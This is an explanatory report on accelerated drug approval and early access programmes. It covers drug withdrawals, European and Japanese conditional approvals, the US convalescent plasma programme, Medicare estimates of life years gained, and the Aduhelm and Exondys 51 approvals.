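At the hearing in October 2022, the committee voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market. FDORA passed two months later, but Congress kept the old procedure for withdrawals the FDA had already proposed, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*. The approval ended on April 6, 2023, 30 months after the FDA proposed withdrawing it, which was too late to affect anyone who was pregnant at the time of the proposal.

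### Faster exits

Companies have contested only three proposals to withdraw an accelerated approval. The dispute over the cancer drug Avastin, which lost its approval for breast cancer in 2011, took 11 months. The dispute over Pepaxto, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, was the first under FDORA's procedure and took seven months. The new procedure shortened the dispute, but it could not shorten the time the FDA took to propose withdrawal. The FDA warned in July 2021 that patients on Pepaxto were dying sooner than patients on a comparison drug, and it proposed withdrawal only two years later, in July 2023.

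Most withdrawals are voluntary, and these can be much quicker. The lymphoma drug umbralisib left the market in May 2022, less than 16 months after approval. Tazemetostat took longer to fail, but its maker acted within days once the evidence was clear. The FDA had given it accelerated approval in 2020 for epithelioid sarcoma, a rare soft-tissue cancer, and for follicular lymphoma. Its confirmatory trial gave lymphoma patients two standard drugs plus either tazemetostat or a placebo.

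By March 6, 2026, 18 of the 318 patients on tazemetostat had developed a new blood cancer, and three of them had died, according to the FDA. No one in the control group had developed one. The 1.7 percent rate known at approval would have meant five or six cases. The trial's independent monitoring committee recommended that all patients stop taking the drug immediately. By March 10 its maker, Ipsen, was withdrawing the drug for both approved uses, as Kandel (2026) reported in *FDA Indications for Tazemetostat in R/R Follicular Lymphoma and Epithelioid Sarcoma*. The FDA recorded the formal withdrawal on June 22.

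Without a control group, doctors might have blamed the second cancers on lenalidomide, one of the standard drugs, which can also cause them. A randomised trial also found harm from Andexxa, which reverses the effect of blood thinners. Dangerous clots formed in 14.6 percent of patients who received it and 6.9 percent of those who received usual care, and it left the US market in December 2025. A confirmatory trial is therefore also a safety test, and often the first with enough patients and a fair comparison.

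When Ipsen withdrew tazemetostat, it also closed its expanded access programmes, so patients with epithelioid sarcoma, who have few other options, lost both ways of getting the drug. The FDA concluded for both cancers that the risks outweigh the benefits. For a patient whose sarcoma was shrinking on the drug, a risk of about one in 18 of a new cancer might still have been worth taking, by the same reasoning that justifies early access for the severely ill. But the new cancers were often fatal or lasting, and some appeared after patients had stopped treatment.

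Some recent withdrawals have been slow. Ocaliva, a drug for a rare liver disease, received accelerated approval in 2016. Its confirmatory trial did not show fewer deaths or transplants, though a comparison with the records of untreated patients looked favourable. The FDA refused full approval but left the drug on the market while it considered more data. In 2025, after finding further safety problems, it asked the manufacturer to withdraw the drug. On September 30, 2026, the agency withdrew approval of lurbinectedin for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy, because a trial had not shown longer survival. Lurbinectedin remains approved as part of a maintenance treatment for the same cancer (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

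A withdrawn drug can also return. Belantamab mafodotin lost its myeloma approval in February 2023 after failing to beat an existing treatment. In late 2025 the FDA approved it again as part of a combination that had outperformed standard treatment, according to AACR's *FDA Approvals in Oncology*. Its return is some reassurance for companies and patients who fear that a promising drug, once withdrawn, will never come back.

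### What doctors did with the bad news

When a drug keeps another approved use, as lurbinectedin has, American doctors can still prescribe it for the use the FDA no longer approves. Catherine Hwang and colleagues studied four such cases among 762,752 commercially insured patients. Craven (2025) reports in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* that monthly use of idelalisib for lymphoma rose by 52 per million patients before the bad news and fell by 63 afterwards. Use of atezolizumab for breast cancer rose by 16 per million and then fell by 28.

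Use of romidepsin, another lymphoma drug, rose by 86 and fell by 344, though the size of the fall is very uncertain (confidence interval 77 to 611). Some doctors kept prescribing it, perhaps sensibly, because its failed trial showed hints of benefit in some types of lymphoma. Hwang and colleagues could not separate the effect of the results from the effects of insurers' decisions or newer drugs.

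They concluded that doctors had responded quickly to the negative trials, even though formal withdrawal followed one to 47 months later. But the negative results had taken between 12 and 113 months to appear, and by then many patients had taken the drugs. RAPS's *Study* reports that more than a quarter of patients with breast, bladder, liver, stomach or small cell lung cancer had received one of three accelerated approval drugs that later lost approved uses, instead of standard care. If doctors usually stop prescribing a drug when they see the evidence, finishing trials sooner will protect more patients than speeding up formal withdrawal.

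### Europe's yearly renewals

An EU conditional authorisation comes with specific obligations, which are named studies with due dates. Every year the company reports on them, and the European Medicines Agency's expert committee reassesses the balance of benefit and risk. The European Commission then decides whether to renew the authorisation. It can also fine a company up to 5 percent of its EU turnover for neglecting its obligations.

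On paper this is stricter than the American system, but regulators have seldom let an authorisation expire. Thirty medicines received one between 2006 and 2016. By the end of that period, 11 had converted to standard authorisation, after an average of about four years, and regulators had revoked no authorisation because a medicine's benefit was not confirmed.

Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how annual renewal can become routine. The EU authorised it in 2014. A trial missed its main goal in 2015, and regulators renewed the authorisation on condition that the company run another, which also missed its main goal in 2022. The expert committee recommended against renewal in September 2023. The company asked for a re-examination, the Commission sent the question back to the committee, and families pleaded to keep the drug. The Commission refused renewal in March 2025,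 more than ten years after the first authorisation.

Regulators had some reason to be patient. Duchenne progresses slowly and varies from boy to boy, so a trial can miss a modest effect. But each renewal made the next one easier to defend, because more families had come to rely on the drug, even though the evidence had changed little.

Europe was also slower to remove belantamab mafodotin, despite requiring annual renewal. The drug's confirmatory trial failed in November 2022, and the American withdrawal, which the manufacturer agreed to, took effect about three months later. In Europe the manufacturer contested the committee's recommendation against renewal, and the authorisation ended in February 2024.

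### Japan's expiring approvals

Since 2014 Japan has offered conditional, time-limited approval for regenerative medicine, including cell and gene therapies. A company must show that its product is probably effective and acceptably safe. It then has up to seven years to prove the benefit and apply again, though the government can extend that period. If it doesn't, the approval ends without the government having to show that the product failed.

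An early test was HeartSheet, made by Terumo, which grew sheets of cells from a patient's own thigh muscle for surgeons to place on the failing heart. Japan approved it in 2015 after a trial with seven patients and no control group. Terumo had five years to compare treated patients with similar patients on ordinary care, but hospitals treated so few people that the government extended the deadline to eight years. In July 2024 a government panel concluded that the results did not show a benefit, and Terumo gave up the product.

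Collategene, AnGes's gene therapy for leg ulcers caused by blocked arteries, received a five-year approval in 2019. The data collected afterwards did not reproduce the benefit seen in earlier trials. AnGes withdrew its application for full approval in June 2024, and sales ended.

Both products left the market without a long legal fight, an advantage over Makena's removal. But HeartSheet had been on sale for almost nine years, with public insurance helping to pay for it, and neither follow-up study assigned patients at random. An expiry date can force a decision, but regulators can postpone the date when the evidence is late, and the decision will still be poorly informed if the study's comparison is weak.

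Japan is now using the same system for treatments made from induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, which are adult cells reprogrammed so that they can grow into other types. In March 2026 it conditionally approved two. *Japan grants conditional, limited approval to a stem cell-based therapy for Parkinson's* (Jackon, 2026) describes one of them, Amchepry, which replaces the dopamine-producing brain cells lost in Parkinson's disease. The other is a sheet of heart muscle cells for severe heart failure. They were tested in trials of seven and eight patients, about as many as in HeartSheet's.

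Patients began receiving both in the autumn. Japan Today's *1st public insurance-covered iPS heart sheet surgery conducted in Japan* reports the first insured operation with the heart sheet. News On Japan's *First Parkinson's Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital* reports that a woman in her fifties received Amchepry there in early October and had returned to work by the end of the month. She has recovered from the surgery, but it is too early to tell whether the cells are helping.

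The medical team plans to treat 75 patients with the heart sheet by 2033, according to Akhbaar 24's *Japan performs first commercial transplant of stem-cell heart patches*. Suppose 30 percent of similar patients would die during the study on ordinary care, and the sheet halves that to 15 percent. Even with 75 patients on ordinary care for comparison, the study would have only about a 60 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference in deaths by the usual standard. If the sheet cut deaths by a third, to 20 percent, the chance would be about 30 percent.

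## Why early access makes evidence harder to collect

Treating more patients would not by itself fix the weak comparison in Japan's heart sheet study. In 2020, an American expanded access programme gave an unproven COVID-19 treatment to more than 94,000 people, and when it closed, nobody knew whether the treatment worked.

### A hundred thousand patients and no control group

The treatment was convalescent plasma, the antibody-containing liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection. Doctors had used it against other infections for more than a century. The Mayo Clinic opened the programme on April 3, planning for 5,000 patients. *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States* (Senefeld, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the programme had enrolled 105,717 patients by August 23, when the FDA authorised plasma for emergency use. All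 the enrolled patients were in hospital with severe COVID-19 or at high risk of it, and 94,287 received plasma.

The programme offered plasma to everyone, so it had no untreated group, and the investigators compared different batches of plasma instead. *Convalescent plasma antibody levels and the risk of death from covid-19* (Joyner, Carter and colleagues) examined 3,082 patients and found fewer deaths among those who received plasma rich in antibodies. The comparison was clever because nobody knew the antibody levels at the time of transfusion, so doctors could not steer the best plasma to particular patients.

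The analysis still had serious limits. It covered about 3 percent of the people treated, and those who got the plasma richest in antibodies had somewhat better oxygen levels to begin with. It also compared antibody-rich plasma only with antibody-poor plasma. If the antibody-poor plasma did harm, the antibody-rich plasma would look better even if it did nothing.

The British RECOVERY trial made the missing comparison by randomly assigning hospital patients to antibody-rich plasma or to usual care alone. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* reports the result.

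| | US antibody comparison | RECOVERY |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | High-antibody and low-antibody plasma | High-antibody plasma and usual care |
| Patients in each | 515 and 561 | 5,795 and 5,763 |
| Deaths | 22.3% and 29.6% in 30 days | 24% and 24% in 28 days |
| Ratio of deaths (95% confidence interval) | 0.75 (0.61 to 0.93) | 1.00 (0.93 to 1.07) |

RECOVERY's confidence interval is compatible with a reduction in deaths of at most about 7 percent. Other trials had similar results. *Convalescent plasma for hospitalized patients with COVID-19* pools trials of antibody-rich plasma covering 15,301 patients and reports a mortality ratio of 0.97.

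Before RECOVERY reported its results, FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn had already misled the public about the American figures. Announcing the emergency authorisation, he said that plasma would save 35 of every 100 patients. He had mistaken a 35 percent difference in risk between two groups of treated patients for the share of patients saved. *FDA chief apologizes for overstating plasma effect on coronavirus* (Reichmann and Perrone, 2020) reports that he corrected himself within two days. Only 24 in 100 of RECOVERY's usual-care patients died, so even a perfect treatment could not have saved 35 in 100 of them.

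Convalescent plasma may help people who get it early. Arturo Casadevall of Johns Hopkins University, one of its main advocates, wanted to test it outside hospital, and his colleagues set up trials in March 2020. He told Michigan Public (2021) that the money took many months to arrive. David Sullivan and colleagues reported in 2022 that 2.9 percent of patients given convalescent plasma in the early-treatment trial needed hospital care, compared with 6.3 percent of those given ordinary plasma. The access programme chose patients by how ill they were, so it probably passed over the people with the most to gain.

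### Sicker patients and thinner records

Without random assignment, the choice of who gets a treatment can hide its effect or even make it appear reversed. Randomised trials have found that steroids save lives in severe COVID-19. Yet in the plasma programme, among patients whose other medicines were recorded, 28.5 percent of those on steroids died, compared with 23.5 percent of those not on them. Steroids looked dangerous in these records because doctors were giving them to the sickest patients.

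Comparing treated patients with earlier untreated ones is no more reliable. The share of the programme's plasma recipients who died within 30 days fell from 36 percent in April 2020 to 22 percent in August. Over those months the epidemic moved to other regions, hospitals learned to treat the disease better, and the mix of patients changed. A researcher who compared August's plasma patients with untreated patients from April would have attributed the effects of all these changes to the plasma.

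Statisticians can adjust only for recorded differences between patients. The Mayo team shortened its forms when hospitals were overwhelmed, and collected information on existing illnesses such as diabetes for only 44,081 patients, or 42 percent. Senefeld and colleagues concede that their design did not ensure that the data were complete or of the highest quality. Follow-up was also incomplete, and Joyner and colleagues assumed in their main analysis that everyone who had left hospital was still alive at 30 days.

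Such gaps can easily be larger than the effect in question. Suppose doctors treat 100 people, keep track of 80 and find that 16 of those 80 have died. The true death rate could be anything from 16 to 36 percent, depending on what happened to the other 20.

### Why join a trial?

When patients can be sure of getting a treatment outside a trial, they have less reason to join a trial that might not give it to them. By August 2020, researchers at New York University had enrolled only 190 of the 300 hospital patients they needed for a plasma trial. Mila Ortigoza, who led the researchers, said many patients preferred the Mayo programme because it guaranteed them plasma (Edney, 2020, *Trump’s push to approve COVID-19 convalescent plasma treatment could delay efforts*).

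The two Johns Hopkins trials were doing much worse, with 60 of a planned 1,100 volunteers. But the Mayo programme could not have taken their volunteers directly, because the trials were for people outside hospital and the programme did not accept them. In The Hospitalist's *Hopeful, but a long way to go*, trial leader Shmuel Shoham explains that most people with the virus never went near a research centre, and most did not want to be in a trial.

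The programme's investigators deny that wider access held back research. Paneth, Casadevall and Joyner (2023), in *The emergency use authorization for COVID‐19 convalescent plasma reduced mortality*, count two randomised plasma trials before the authorisation and 18 between then and September 2021. They infer that the authorisation encouraged trials. The count shows that access didn't make trials impossible, but it is weak evidence that the authorisation encouraged them, because the second period was much longer and trials take time to organise.

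Hospitals also had a choice between running a trial and offering plasma through the early access programme. Gustafson, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Estimated Clinical Trial Capacity of Sites Participating in the COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma*, looked up the research records of 2,239 sites in the programme. In the two years before the pandemic, 1,018 of them had started at least one randomised trial of a drug or biological product. Only 78 sites started a randomised trial of plasma before the authorisation. Some of the others may have preferred the programme because it was easier. But nearly half of all the sites had started no trial of any kind in those two years, and their patients would probably have had no other way to get plasma.

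### Thirty thousand transplants

An earlier American episode lasted far longer. In the late 1980s, oncologists began treating breast cancer with doses of chemotherapy high enough to destroy patients' bone marrow. They removed some marrow or blood stem cells beforehand and returned them afterwards. The FDA had little control over the treatment because the drugs were already on the market and the agency does not license medical procedures.

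The first results looked excellent, partly because transplant candidates had to be fairly young and fit. In 1997, Zia Rahman and colleagues at the MD Anderson Cancer Center reported on 1,581 women with metastatic breast cancer who had all received ordinary chemotherapy. Those who would have qualified for a transplant lived for a median of 30 months, compared with 17 for the rest, so selection alone had produced a 13-month advantage.

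Many insurers refused to pay for a treatment they considered experimental. In December 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million to the family of Nelene Fox, whose insurer had turned her down, and several states passed laws requiring coverage. Richard Rettig and colleagues estimate in *False Hope* (2007) that more than 30,000 women had the procedure before trials showed that it didn't work. Most of them had it outside randomised trials.

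A woman whose insurer would pay for a transplant had little reason to accept random assignment, so the trials filled very slowly. One trial in metastatic cancer took about seven years to randomise 199 women. Edward Stadtmauer and colleagues reported in 2000 that 32 percent of its transplant group were alive after three years, compared with 38 percent of the group on conventional chemotherapy, a difference that chance could easily explain. Another trial took from 1991 to 1998 to randomise 785 women whose cancer had spread only to the lymph nodes. It found no survival advantage from the high-dose treatment, and 33 women died from it.

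Because so few trials had finished, a fraudulent one carried great weight. In 1995 Werner Bezwoda of the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa published a randomised trial in which high doses doubled survival in metastatic disease. In 1999 he reported a benefit in earlier-stage cancer too, at a meeting where researchers presented four other trials that found no survival benefit. American researchers who hoped to build on his work went to Johannesburg to check it. They found records that did not match his presentation, no signed consent forms, and no sign that the ethics committee had approved the study. Bezwoda admitted misrepresenting his results, the journal retracted the 1995 paper in 2001 after a second audit, and demand for the procedure collapsed.

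### Surrogates that confirm surrogates

Donald Berry and colleagues later pooled 15 randomised trials of the transplants in earlier-stage breast cancer, involving 6,210 women. High-dose chemotherapy delayed relapse but did not significantly lengthen life, so researchers who measured only relapse would have concluded that the treatment worked.

Early access lets control patients switch to the drug being tested, which makes its effect on survival harder to detect. Suppose the drug adds six months of life and half the control patients switch in time to get the full benefit. The average difference between the groups then falls to three months, and the trial needs about four times as many patients, because the number needed rises with the square of the precision required. It is therefore tempting to measure only progression, which happens before most patients switch.

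But then one surrogate is used to confirm another, as with the cancer drugs that won full approval for delaying progression. Bishal Gyawali and colleagues (2019) examined 93 cancer uses with accelerated approval and found that in about a fifth, the confirmatory trial used the same surrogate as the original trial. Those trials did not test the link between the surrogate and benefit to patients.

### When the law keeps results out

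Some evidence is never collected because regulators forbid it. Risdiplam is an oral drug for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. For a year before the drug's European approval in March 2021, Roche supplied it in Germany to patients who could not have the existing treatments, often because a curved spine made spinal injections too risky. Hahn, Günther and colleagues (2022) report in *Short-term safety results from compassionate use of risdiplam* that 134 people enrolled and 111 took the drug.

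Doctors had to report every side effect, and they recorded 130, ten of them serious. They also noted each patient's motor function at the start, such as whether the patient could sit unaided. But nobody systematically recorded whether motor function changed, because the German rules on compassionate use did not allow for collecting effectiveness data.

A second measurement would have taken little effort, and these patients were unusual, some in their fifties. It might not have resolved much, because treatment lasted an average of only five months in the severe form of the disease and three and a half in the milder form. Still, an adult deciding whether to take risdiplam would have preferred 111 imperfect observations of its effects to none.

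Other countries have similar rules. Polak and colleagues quote Austrian guidance that forbids systematic collection of safety or effectiveness data when a doctor requests a drug for a named patient, and Swedish regulators told them that no data collection is allowed. Belgium used to permit only safety data, for use within the programme, and has since relaxed this slightly. Regulators worry that companies would otherwise run cheap, poor studies and present them as compassionate use. That worry is reasonable, but a rule against substituting such data for a trial would address it. A ban on collecting data also prevents later patients from benefiting from what could be learned from early ones.

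### When uncontrolled data are enough

Regulators sometimes accept expanded access data. Polak and colleagues count 49 drug uses that the FDA or its European counterpart approved by 2018 based at least partly on such data, 31 of them for rare diseases. For cholic acid, which treats rare inherited disorders of bile production, all the evidence came from two access programmes with 63 and 22 patients.

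*Applying real-world data from expanded-access ("compassionate use") patients to drug development* (Wasser and Greenblatt, 2023) lists uridine triacetate among the other drugs approved on expanded access data alone. It is an antidote for overdoses of the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil. About 96 percent of the 135 patients who took it survived, compared with 16 percent of 25 earlier overdose patients on supportive care. Selection could explain part of that gap, but hardly all of it. With plasma, the gap was seven percentage points in a disease that most hospital patients survived anyway, so modest differences between patients could have produced it.

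Researchers can also use these data to answer questions that need no control group. The plasma programme showed that serious transfusion reactions were rare, at under 1 percent. When British officials assessed the cost of the skin cancer drug ipilimumab, records showed that 258 early access patients used an average of 1.19 vials each, compared with 1.51 in the main trial, which lowered the estimate.

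Wasser and Greenblatt warn, however, that standardised data systems may be too expensive for small companies, and want the FDA to agree with companies early about which data to collect.

### The French bargain

France makes data collection a condition of early access. Under the scheme it introduced in July 2021, the national health authority can authorise a drug for a serious, rare or disabling disease when patients have no suitable treatment and cannot wait. The drug must be presumed innovative, and trial results must strongly suggest that it works. The authorisation lasts up to a year and can be renewed. Public insurance pays for the drug, while the company must follow a protocol for recording how patients fare and must pay hospitals for collecting the data.

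This is nearly the opposite of the German arrangement, and better. A company that wants its authorisation renewed has a reason to chase missing forms, and doctors are allowed to record whether patients improved. Complete records still depend on hospital staff finding the time, which the plasma programme's staff often couldn't. Even complete French records cover only people who took the drug. They can reveal a dramatic recovery or an unexpected harm, but they would not have shown that plasma made no difference in hospital.

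### Drawing lots for a scarce treatment

When there isn't enough of a treatment for everyone, some patients will go without it however doctors choose who gets it. Choosing them at random creates a control group without reducing the number of patients treated. Britain's Medical Research Council did this in 1947, when it didn't have enough streptomycin, the first effective drug against tuberculosis, for everyone who needed it. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients who got the drug had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who got bed rest alone.

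A lottery can still favour those with the most to gain. Doctors might give a 60 percent chance to patients likely to benefit greatly and a 20 percent chance to the rest. Researchers then compare winners with losers within each group, because patients likely to benefit greatly would make up a larger share of all winners than of all losers.

Small lotteries provide little evidence, though. If a company has 20 courses for 100 patients, and the drug halves the death rate from 40 to 20 percent, comparing the treated and untreated patients has less than an even chance of detecting the benefit. Patients who lose the lottery also have to agree to follow-up, which they may resent. And a lottery is justified only while the drug is in short supply.

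Gustafson and colleagues suggest the cluster crossover trial as another design for hospitals with little research experience. Each hospital gives all suitable patients the treatment for one period and usual care for another, in random order. Staff don't have to randomise anyone at the bedside. Patients can still object to the option their hospital is using, but they can't easily get the other one unless another hospital is nearby.

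The most dependable remedy is to have a trial running before access widens, as FDORA now encourages for accelerated approval. Britain did this in the pandemic. In April 2020, its chief medical officers urged hospitals to enrol patients in national trials instead of giving them unproven treatments outside a trial. The RECOVERY trial limited the work for hospitals by using short online forms and taking data on deaths from routine health records, and 177 hospital organisations took part.

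The American programme enrolled 24,592 patients in April and May 2020, more than twice as many as RECOVERY used to test plasma. Had hospitals randomly assigned half of them to usual care, the United States could have had an answer that summer. The plasma would have varied widely in quality, because no test for antibody levels was ready for wide use, but it was the same plasma doctors were already giving patients. *Convalescent Plasma Use in the United States was inversely correlated with COVID-19 mortality* (Casadevall, Dragotakes and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 500,000 Americans received plasma under the access programme and the emergency authorisation.

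## What patients gained and how the pathways were abused

Convalescent plasma did little for most recipients, but early access to some cancer drugs has added years to patients' lives. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that Americans on Medicare gained 76,164 years of life between 2012 and 2022 because accelerated approval gave them new cancer drugs before confirmatory trials had finished. Three approvals accounted for 68.4 percent of those years.

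Naci and colleagues estimated that 178,708 people had early access to drugs for 90 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. They counted patients who started a drug after its accelerated approval but before the FDA converted the approval to a regular one or the company withdrew the use, up to the end of 2020. Medicare publishes how many people take each drug but not what they take it for, so the researchers estimated the split between uses from a large private insurer's records.

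To estimate what these people gained, the researchers used median survival from clinical trials, both with the new drug and with the control treatment. They assumed that a patient's risk of dying stays the same from month to month, which makes average survival equal to the median divided by 0.69. If a drug raised the median from 12 months to 18, for example, average survival would rise from about 17 months to 26. The count stopped at the end of 2022, so it leaves out any later gains for patients still alive then.

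Patients gained about five months on average, but the gain varied greatly between cancers. The table shows the gain per patient, and the cost per life year for lung cancer and myeloma, calculated from the study's totals.

| Cancer | Patients | Life years gained | Gain per patient | Extra cost per life year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 21,695 | 34,965 | 1.6 years | $26,000 |
| Lung cancer | 30,501 | 22,286 | 9 months | $90,000 |
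| Multiple myeloma | 19,455 | 8,159 | 5 months | $380,000 |
| Breast cancer | 31,245 | 1,648 | 19 days | $4.5 million |

The three most valuable approvals were nivolumab for melanoma, pembrolizumab for non-small-cell lung cancer, and the chemotherapy drug pemetrexed combined with pembrolizumab for the same disease. Nivolumab and pembrolizumab are immunotherapies, which help the immune system attack tumours. Of the 90 uses, only ten added half a year or more per patient. Another 35 added less than that, 41 added nothing, and four shortened patients' lives.

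Some of those 41 may have helped, because Naci and colleagues assumed no gain when no survival data existed. Other choices made the drugs look better. Nivolumab had three accelerated approvals for melanoma that the researchers could not tell apart in insurance records, and the main estimate attributes all the drug's use to the one with the largest survival gain. The researchers also counted gains that were not statistically significant and did not count side effects or quality of life.

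Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion on these drugs, or $263,371 per life year gained. American assessors commonly treat $100,000 to $150,000 as good value. If early access had been limited to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost would have been $178,728 per life year. Much of the poor value therefore came from drugs that stayed on the market a long time without proof.

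### The larger estimate

Drug companies cite a higher figure. Johnson & Johnson's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology* presents a company-funded study estimating that 69 cancer treatments given accelerated approval added about 263,000 life years between 2006 and 2022. Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs*, give the range as 148,000 to 368,000 life years, for about 911,000 patients. They work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group that drug companies fund, and conclude that the programme is working as intended.

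The industry study covers patients of all ages over a longer period. It has about five times as many patients as the Medicare study but only about three and a half times as many life years gained, so its average gain per patient is smaller, at roughly three and a half months. Its higher total does not mean that the drugs worked better.

Naci and colleagues object that the industry study left out 47 percent of eligible uses, took patient numbers from a private database without giving details, and relied partly on non-randomised studies. These are good reasons to trust the Medicare estimate more, although most of the difference in the totals comes from the number of patients.

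Any such estimate also depends on what would have happened without accelerated approval. Naci and colleagues in effect assume that each successful drug would have arrived on the day its approval converted. A company that couldn't sell its drug in the meantime might have finished the trial sooner, or run out of money and dropped the drug. Both studies start too late to include the early HIV drugs or imatinib, which transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia after its approval in 2001. The pathway's total benefit since 1992 is therefore probably larger than the Medicare figure suggests.

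### Patients on drugs that failed

Of the Medicare patients with early access, 45.3 percent took a drug for a use in which trials later showed that it prolonged life. Another 48.2 percent took one for a use with no survival benefit, and evidence was still missing for the rest. About 17 percent took a drug for a use that companies later withdrew, and by 2020 that share had reached 25.8 percent.

Breast cancer shows how patients can end up on the weaker drugs even when many approvals succeed. Three of the six breast cancer uses prolonged life. Those three moved to full approval after an average of 16.3 months in the early access period, while uses without a survival benefit spent an average of 36.4 months there, and patients kept starting them.

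In the study that RAPS reports, more than a quarter of patients received a later-withdrawn drug instead of standard care. The share was 38.8 percent in liver cancer and 41.4 percent in stomach cancer. Across all five cancers, it fell from 35.5 percent before the negative trial results were published to 15.7 percent afterwards, still about one in six new courses of treatment.

These patients did not necessarily die sooner, because a drug that fails to beat standard care may be no worse than it. But some lost the chance to try a treatment with better evidence behind it, at a time when nobody knew the new drug would fail.

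*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) found that 19 of 46 cancer approvals, or 41 percent, had improved neither survival nor quality of life after more than five years. In a reply, Patterson and colleagues similarly object that journalists took this to mean the drugs don't work, when many had only failed to beat the existing treatment, often in patients less ill than those in the original trial. They add that counting approvals gives a rarely used drug the same weight as a widely used one.

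The objection about popularity is fair, but Naci and colleagues answered it in their later Medicare study. They weighted each drug by how many people took it and still found more patients on drugs without a survival benefit than on drugs with one.

### Aduhelm and the rescue of a weak application

Accelerated approval is meant for drugs that don't have clinical results yet. When the FDA used it to approve Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease in June 2021, two large trials had already measured whether the drug slowed patients' decline.

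Biogen had stopped both trials in March 2019, after an early analysis suggested that neither would succeed. When more data came in, one trial showed 22 percent slower decline on the high dose, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other showed no benefit. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's outside advisers voted that the favourable trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain.

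The FDA then turned to accelerated approval, using the removal of amyloid plaques as its surrogate endpoint. Three members of the advisory committee resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history."

The FDA already had contradictory clinical results from about 3,300 patients. By relying on the surrogate instead, it gave less weight to better evidence. The drug also carried a real risk, since about a third of patients on the high dose developed brain swelling, although most had no symptoms from it.

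Two committees of the House of Representatives reported in December 2022 that the approval process was "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019. FDA staff had also worked with Biogen on a joint briefing document for the advisers who were supposed to judge the drug independently. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the committees' investigation raised the possibility that the FDA had used accelerated approval to avoid the evidence requirements for full approval.

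Biogen defended its conduct, and an internal FDA review found the contacts appropriate. Frequent meetings are normal for drugs that treat serious diseases, so the 115 contacts are little evidence of wrongdoing on their own. The joint briefing document is harder to defend, because the advisers received a single account that the company had helped write.

Many patients wanted the drug anyway. The Alzheimer's Association, the largest American patient group for the disease, had campaigned for approval because patients had no treatment that slowed it. The surrogate later gained some support from a trial of lecanemab, a rival antibody that clears the same plaques, in which patients declined 27 percent more slowly than those on placebo. Clearing plaques was therefore reasonable to try, but that does not excuse the FDA for approving Aduhelm when the drug's own trials had conflicting results.

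Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed companies, insurers, patient groups and experts, and heard that a drug is less likely to succeed if its maker turns to accelerated approval as a "salvage option". Regulators could therefore treat an application that follows a disappointing clinical trial as a warning sign. The company needs to explain specifically why the surrogate should count for more than the trial.

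### Exondys 51 and a very small surrogate

Sarepta Therapeutics has won accelerated approval for four treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, each time with strong support from families. The disease affects roughly one in 3,500 to 5,000 newborn boys. Boys with Duchenne lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. Most can no longer walk by their early teens, and their hearts and lungs fail later.

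Three of the treatments work by exon skipping. Cells read the dystrophin gene in segments called exons, and in many patients some exons are missing, so the remaining ones no longer fit together. The drugs make cells skip one more exon so that the rest fit together again and the cells can make a shortened form of dystrophin. People with a milder disease, Becker muscular dystrophy, naturally make a shortened form too, typically at 10 to 50 percent of the normal level.

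That comparison made dystrophin a plausible surrogate, if the drugs produced enough of it. Key FDA staff thought that about 10 percent of the normal level would be reasonably likely to help patients. Eteplirsen, which Sarepta sells as Exondys 51, produced less than 1 percent in its trials, and boys who took it did no better on a six-minute walk test. In April 2016, after hearing from dozens of families, an advisory committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval.

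The FDA approved the drug that September. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, overruled her reviewers, arguing that even a small amount of dystrophin might help and that a fatal disease warranted flexibility. Ellis Unger, one of those reviewers, recorded that Woodcock had also warned that Sarepta might run out of money for research without an approval. A company's finances are not evidence that its present drug works, though concern for future drugs is understandable.

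Families believe they have seen eteplirsen work. *This Pittsburgh man with a rare form of muscular dystrophy* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026) profiles Billy Ellsworth, who receives infusions at a children's hospital and is described as "bucking the odds". Eteplirsen may well account for some of his health, but Duchenne varies so much that only a controlled trial could separate the drug's effect from luck. Ten years after the approval, Sarepta has still not produced the required confirmatory results.

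The FDA approved golodirsen (Vyondys 53) in 2019 and casimersen (Amondys 45) in 2021, again because they raised dystrophin. One trial, ESSENCE, was supposed to confirm that both worked. It randomly assigned 228 boys aged 6 to 13, in a 2:1 ratio, to weekly infusions of one of the drugs or a placebo. After 96 weeks, the researchers compared how quickly the two groups could climb four steps.

The treated boys did better by 0.06 steps per second, according to NeurologyLive's *FDA Accepts Sarepta's sNDAs for Casimersen and Golodirsen for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* (2026). If the drugs did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about 31 percent of such trials. Walking tests showed no significant benefit either. The drugs did raise dystrophin, as in the earlier trials, so ESSENCE confirmed the effect on the surrogate without showing that it helps patients.

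Sarepta blames part of the result on the pandemic. When it left out about 23 boys who entered the trial during that period, many of whom missed consecutive doses, the remaining data suggested that the disease had slowed. Missed doses could hide a benefit. But a company that chooses which patients to leave out after seeing the results can often find a favourable group, so the finding needs a new trial to support it.

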